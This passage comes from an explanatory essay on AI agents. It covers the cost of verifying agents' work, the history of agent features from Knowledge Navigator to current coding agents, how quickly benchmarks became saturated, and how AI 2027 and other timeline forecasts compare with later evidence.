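The calculation assumes that the check catches every failure and accepts every good result. It also assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success, which is often false because agents tend to fail repeatedly at the same tasks. A sensible firm would pass the job to an employee after one failure. The agent is then worth using if the employee's work would cost more than $80, the same threshold as before.

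When a program can check an agent's work at almost no cost, the total cost depends mostly on the price of computation. If an agent proves a theorem once in every 100 attempts, at $10 per attempt, and a proof checker rejects the failures for free, each proof costs $1,000. At $1 per attempt, it costs $100. If a person had to check every attempt at $30 each, the same price cut would lower the cost only from $4,000 to $3,100. Cheaper computation therefore lowers costs much more for mathematics and well-tested software than for reports that a person has to read.

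An unreliable check can make an agent look cheaper than it is. Suppose the check in the original example misses one failure in ten. Out of 100 attempts, the firm accepts 55 results, five of them wrong, and the apparent cost per accepted result falls from $80 to $73. If each wrong result later does $500 of damage, the true cost per accepted result is $118. A firm that tracks only how many results pass review would record this as an improvement.

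The largest saving comes when an agent is reliable enough for spot checks. At a 99% success rate, checking every result costs about $40 per accepted result, compared with $11.50 for checking one in 20. Even counting the errors they miss, spot checks are cheaper overall as long as each missed error does less than about $3,000 of damage.

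## How earlier features arrived and what forecasters expect next

Some features once promised for agents are now common in ordinary products, and how long they took gives a rough idea of how long the others might take. As early as 1987, Apple's short film *Knowledge Navigator* showed a professor asking a talking assistant on his computer to gather recent research on deforestation for a lecture. The assistant also handles his phone calls and reminds him of appointments.

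By 1994 researchers had working software agents. Oren Etzioni and Daniel Weld of the University of Washington built an "Internet Softbot" that accepted a goal, such as sending certain budget memos to a colleague at another university, worked out which commands would achieve it and ran them. It had no language model, but it otherwise fits Willison's definition of an agent. However, its makers had to describe every command to it by hand, and it couldn't use any service they had left out. General Magic, founded by former Apple staff, promised agents that would travel across a network to compare prices and buy tickets for their owners. This depended on shops and airlines adopting its software. AT&T opened a network for such agents in 1994 and closed it two years later.

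Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built agents that learned by watching their users. Her email agent predicted what the user would do with each message and calculated its confidence in the prediction. It suggested an action if its confidence was above one threshold and acted by itself if its confidence was above a second, higher one. The user set both thresholds. This is still a sensible design for an agent that has to earn trust, but it works only if the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models have not consistently improved at this.

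### Four features and their dates

Language models removed the need to describe every service by hand, because a model can read a web page or a manual written for people. The promises in the table below go back to earlier decades, while the other three columns cover only systems built on language models. The entries are early, well-known examples, because any claim to be first in this field is open to dispute.

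| Feature | Promise | Public showing | Product | Part of ordinary products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | 1976: MIT's Programmer's Apprentice project | March 2024: Cognition's Devin | September 2024: Replit Agent | April 2025: agent mode for all users of GitHub Copilot in the editor VS Code |
| Web and computer use | 1994: General Magic | September 2022: Adept's ACT-1 | October 2024: Anthropic's computer use, in a test version for developers | July 2025: ChatGPT agent |
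| Long research reports | 1987: *Knowledge Navigator* | March 2023: AutoGPT | December 2024: Google's Deep Research | March 2025: free version of Google's Gemini |
| Memory across sessions | 1994: Maes's learning agents | April 2023: Generative Agents, simulated townspeople who remember one another | February 2024: ChatGPT's memory, for some users | September 2024: free version of ChatGPT |

Companies were quick to sell what language models could do once they could do it at all. Coding agents went from public demonstration to ordinary product in 13 months, memory in 17 months, research reports in two years, and web and computer use in almost three years. The demonstrations themselves came between 28 and 48 years after the features were promised.

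However, one to three years is too optimistic an estimate for the features still missing, because the table includes only features that arrived. General Magic also promised agents that could shop without supervision. Nobody has yet shown that agents can do this dependably, so including it would add a wait of more than 30 years that is still going on.

Some features also arrived in a weaker form than promised. ChatGPT's memory usefully stores facts and draws on old conversations, but it does not make the model better at a job in its third month than in its first. A feature can also be released without being widely used. The announcement of ChatGPT agent opened with an animation of it booking a trip, but computer-using agents of this kind struggled to find many users, as *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) points out. The coding agent Claude Code, by contrast,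 was earning Anthropic more than $500 million a year by September 2025, after its use had grown more than tenfold in three months.

### AutoGPT and the "year of the agent"

In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, a free program that let the model prompt itself. The user typed a goal, and AutoGPT split it into steps, searched the web, saved files and decided what to do next. Within about a month, more than 100,000 people had bookmarked it on GitHub. Many users found that it repeated the same steps and ran up a bill.

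AutoGPT had most of the parts of a present-day agent, including tools, notes and a loop, but its model, GPT-4, was not good enough. METR later estimated GPT-4's 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes. On METR's curve, with a slope of 0.6, such a model would complete about 8% of one-hour tasks. An agent's design is a poor guide to its ability, since much the same loop that failed in 2023 translated half a million lines of code in 2026.

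The next promises were for 2025, and the London newspaper City AM looked back on them at the end of that year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had predicted that the first agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and "materially change the output of companies". Dario Amodei of Anthropic had expected AI to match a PhD student's abilities. Maryam Ashoori of IBM had called 2025 "the year of the agent", citing a survey of 1,000 developers of business AI in which 99% were working on agents.

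City AM concluded that it had not been the year of the agent. In any single business function, such as marketing or IT, no more than 10% of firms were scaling agents. Staff often had to override the agents, audit their work and fix their mistakes, so the agents sometimes created work instead of reducing it.

Lifland and Kokotajlo gave a more favourable verdict, although they were grading predictions they had helped to write. Their scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted that personal assistants would struggle to become popular while specialised coding and research agents began to transform their professions. They judged this fairly accurate, except for the prediction that people would often give coding agents instructions through Slack or Teams.

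These verdicts are compatible because City AM was looking at businesses in general, and Lifland and Kokotajlo mainly at programming. The first half of Altman's sentence was about right, since coding agents did join the workforce, but the second half was premature for most companies. Even at the unusually keen software company that He and colleagues studied, output per developer did not double until April 2026. Amodei's comparison was half right at best. In mid-2026, the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did all the engineering a doctoral student would do for a paper, but still produced two papers that deserved rejection.

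### How long hard benchmarks lasted

Companies choose when to launch a product, so launch dates are an imperfect record of when an ability arrived. A benchmark has a fixed release date, so the time until models solve most of its problems is another measure of how fast a promised ability arrives.

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025. The best model at the time solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the only problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated 14 months after its launch.

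ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the game-like test described earlier, lasted about as long. Test-takers have to work out the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2025, reasoning models scored in the low single digits and the average human test-taker scored 60%. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026, 11 months later. The first version of the test, from 2019, lasted five years.

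Shorter benchmark lifetimes don't prove that models now improve five times as fast. Benchmark makers usually want problems just beyond the best current models, and models master a test sooner when it starts closer to what they can already do. Developers also spend far more on each attempt than they did in 2019. The benchmarks contain mistakes too. In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems, so some early failures may have been correct answers marked wrong.

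Scores on successive tests also can't be joined into one long trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that each test measures something different, and that nobody can forecast future models' scores on tests hard enough to challenge them, because those tests don't exist yet. By 2018, language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension benchmark while remaining useless for most tasks. A test's short lifetime is good evidence that it's risky to write that AI cannot reach a given score, but much weaker evidence about when the corresponding job will change.

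### How past forecasts turned out

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to grade because it makes many numerical predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated a pace for each one, with 50% meaning that a measure had made half the progress the scenario described. The combined pace was about 65% in February 2026. By July, further data had raised their preliminary estimate to about 75%.

*AI 2027* describes a rapid climb from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, from 21 to about 33 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the climb would start after 32 months and end after 51, running from December 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected somewhat later dates than this calculation gives, because they thought that growth in computing power and research staff would slow.

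The average conceals large differences:

| Measure, 2025 | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Month when the leading developer's valuation reached $500 billion | June | October |
| METR's 80% horizon, against the scenario's central model | – | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
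| The same, against the curve first published | – | 0.66 times the predicted pace |

The last two rows differ because the curve in the original chart contained an error. SWE-bench Verified was also flawed, since OpenAI's audit found that 82 of its problems had overly strict tests. A model that fixed every problem properly but failed those tests would have scored 84%, slightly less than the scenario predicted. Forecasters in a separate survey also overshot, expecting 88% by the end of 2025, when the best result was 81%. They underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

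Second Thoughts objects that the 65% figure rests mainly on benchmark scores and data centres, which don't directly measure what AI can do in the world. The closest measure of that is how much AI speeds up software research, where progress was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. A reply points out that the leading developers' revenue later overtook the scenario's figures. This is a fair answer because customers don't pay for benchmark scores, though they may pay for a tool that needs constant supervision.

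The speed-up then went from the weakest item to the strongest. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project used METR's report on Anthropic to calculate that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Part of that change must come from measuring the speed-up differently, because the forecasters had switched from their own estimates to METR's judgement about a single company.

Expert panels, by contrast, have more often underestimated progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, *superforecasters* (people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests) gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*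 (2026), the Institute concludes from recent benchmark results that its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

Individual forecasters close to the field have expected both too much and too little. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, tested a fast scenario he had taken seriously, in which METR's 50% horizon would reach eight hours by August 2025. METR's first estimate for GPT-5, released that month, was just over two hours, and METR's estimates did not pass eight hours until February 2026. A year after that post, Greenblatt was too cautious about how much AI would speed up progress. According to Mowshowitz, he expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

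Forecasts may be more accurate when they separate kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, on software tasks that are cheap to check and need few new ideas, agents will have a 50% horizon of years to decades but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. The port of Bun, which Sumner thought would have taken three engineers a year, is the kind of success this forecast describes, though one success can't establish a 50% rate. An average over all software work would hide both the enormous projects agents complete and the small ones they fail.

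### What forecasters expect now

The AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed current forecasts, and they have moved a long way in a year. They concern three milestones:

- An *Automated Coder* exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* exists when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers with no AI.
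- A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work.

The first two definitions compare AI without people to people without AI, but a real company has both. A company could reach either milestone and still do far better with its staff than without them. Neither milestone requires agents to be dependable.

At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation (the "Automated Coder") was late 2029, and Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's forward to mid-2028 and Lifland's forward by a similar amount. In August both dates moved slightly earlier again.

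The August update also changed the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge a large weakness in forecasting from METR's horizons, since nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They prefer to extrapolate u, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They estimate how long u − 1 takes to double, because a speed-up of 1 means no effect. Going from 1.5 to 5, for example, takes u − 1 from 0.5 to 4, which is three doublings. This method avoids the uncertain target, but its starting value is also uncertain because programmers are poor judges of their own speed.

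#### The November update

METR's report on Anthropic then changed the forecast abruptly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from the report that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Crediting AI with 80% of the extra speed in METR's estimate of 1.9 times gives roughly that figure. Three months earlier, even Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

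All the contributors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The contributors give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

Several methods lead to similar dates. Continuing the recent growth in models' research taste gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic's index of how much research Claude leads gives late 2027, and extrapolating staff's self-reported productivity gives mid-2028. The project's full model gives February 2027, counting only runs that match METR's estimate of the present speed-up. Also requiring those runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May moves the date later.

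That agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the methods share inputs. Anthropic's models produced the ratings for its index, and METR treated the staff polls as very weak evidence. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as their biggest single influence, but the public version omits most of its best evidence. METR also would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3. If AI accounts for 80% of that gain, its contribution is a speed-up of about 1.24, which is within the range Greenblatt expected before the report. So at the low end of METR's range, forecasters would have had much less reason to move their dates.

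In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the update is in the right direction but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people are overreacting, but thinks many of the new forecasts only make up for a failure to update earlier.

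The condition about a slowdown matters because the companies might slow down. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in the autumn, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it. If the companies do slow down, a late arrival will not show that the forecast was wrong about the technology.

#### Panels, crowds and surveys

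The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects far slower progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's April and May survey on *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), defined here as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast was an 80% chance that most panellists will agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming they do, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

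The condition makes those years look earlier than the panel actually expects. For example, if there is an 80% chance of AGI this century, and half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%.

In July 2026, the combined forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900). The first question requires a single system that can pass a modest Turing test, solve language puzzles and school mathematics, and learn an old Atari game. The second also requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, so it could remain open even if AI could do every office job.

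In autumn 2023, before most of the agents discussed here existed, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every *occupation* by 2116. An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so a 69-year delay between the two is implausible. Both questions assumed that science would continue without major disruption, so that assumption can't explain the gap. The difference in wording alone changed the forecast by more than most optimists and sceptics disagree.

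| Forecaster | Made | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | under 50% |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
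| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system", including a robot | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | spring 2026 | AGI in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | autumn 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | autumn 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |

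Only the forecasts in the first three rows take METR's report into account. The Institute's panel might give earlier dates today, but probably not 2027, because its definition requires excellence in every occupation and the panellists must agree that it has happened. Forecasters working on the same project can disagree this much too. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that contributed to the *AI 2027* forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as its co-forecasters did.

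### From a gap to a date

A reader who distrusts all these milestones can start instead from the gap between tests and real work. If a horizon doubles every D months and has to grow by a factor of G, the time it needs is

t = D × log₂ G

Closing the 33-fold gap that Naam calculated from OpenAI's internal records requires about five doublings in the length of tasks that agents can complete. At METR's reported 3.6 months per doubling, that would take 18 months, or until April 2028 counting from October 2026. At 12 months per doubling, it would take five years. Once the gap closed, OpenAI's agents would succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine hours, up from 16 minutes.

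| Gap | 3.6 months per doubling | 7 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4 months | 7 months | 1 year |
| 7-fold | 10 months | 20 months | 2.8 years |
| 33-fold | 18 months | 2.9 years | 5 years |
| 100-fold | 2 years | 3.9 years | 6.6 years |

The first two rows roughly match the range that remains if OpenAI's task lengths are for experienced staff and METR's are for newcomers. An error in the size of the gap matters less than it seems to, because even a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings, as Naam concedes. At the fastest pace, tripling the gap from 33-fold to 100-fold adds less than six months.

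*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports this use of METR's data. METR had treated the time each task takes people as exactly known, and the reanalysis adds the uncertainty in those times. A systematic error in them as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. In the calculation above, a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the fastest pace. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's better contractors took on the harder tasks, but this possible bias remains untested.

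The more serious problem is that the 3.6-month figure comes from tests, but the horizon has to grow on real work. OpenAI's records allow a direct but fragile estimate of that growth. From March to October 2026, the 50% horizon calculated from them grew 2.6-fold, doubling every five months. At that pace, a 33-fold increase would take just over two years. The 80% horizon grew 1.3-fold, a pace of one doubling in about 18 months, so the same increase would take nearly eight years. But changing March's success rate on long tasks by two percentage points would reduce the eight years to about two.

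The target may also move. The formula treats nine hours as a fixed goal, but the test horizon keeps growing. For real work to catch up with a target that doubles every M months, the time needed is

t = log₂ G / (1/D − 1/M)

If the time horizons for real work and tests both double every 3.6 months, the gap between them stays at 33-fold. If the test horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the real-work horizon every seven, the gap grows to about 180-fold in 18 months, even as the real-work horizon rises from 16 minutes to about an hour and a half. So the gap could be widening, as Naam claims, while agents improve rapidly at real work.

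Which formula applies depends on the purpose. The first is right for a firm that wants its monthly close done, because that task barely changes and a growing gap between test results and performance on real work doesn't matter to the firm. Someone who uses test results to predict when AI research will run by itself needs the second, because that prediction assumes performance on real work improves as fast as test results.

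### Why the pace is hard to judge

The same term can mean different things at different times or to different forecasters. To Apple's film-makers, a "research report" was a reading list, but now it is a long document with references. Metaculus's definition of "AGI" involves a robot and a Turing test, while the Forecasting Research Institute's depends on the opinion of a panel. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI", which Amodei describes as smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. People could argue for years about whether a given model fits that description, so Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to construct a testable version of the forecast before arguing against it.

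The measurements also favour work that is easy to mark. Witkin's critique lists several differences that METR acknowledges between its original tasks and ordinary ones. None of the tasks involved working with or against other agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few carried a penalty for mistakes. An agent that improved only at undoing harmless errors would score higher on METR's chart but be no safer with a company's bank account. Marking judgement tasks well is slow and expensive, so forecasters will probably have less data on them to extrapolate from for some time.

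Many forecasters have a stake in what they predict. Companies that sell agents benefit from forecasts of early dates. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, credited agents with letting him cut his support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, and Salesforce sells such agents to others. OpenAI has set itself a target of March 2028 for an AI researcher, so its progress reports are partly reports on whether it is meeting its own target. Forecasters independent of these companies can have a stake too. The AI Futures Project calls for a pause in the same post as its forecast for 2027, and an early date makes that call more urgent. This doesn't prove bias, since people who honestly expect dangerous AI in 2027 would naturally want a pause. The project has also published grades of its own predictions, which is a stronger reason to take it seriously than its motives are to dismiss it. Redwood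 Research gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction that could be proved wrong.

Optimists can get too little credit because people tend to stop counting an ability as artificial intelligence once it is routine, a habit researchers have complained about since the 1970s. Apple's professor could now get his reading list on deforestation from a free chatbot, and he would probably not think of it as an agent. Discussion then centres on the features that don't work, so agents can seem unfinished however much they improve. The only real protection against this is to write predictions down in advance, with a date and a test for each, and few forecasts before *AI 2027* did so in such detail.
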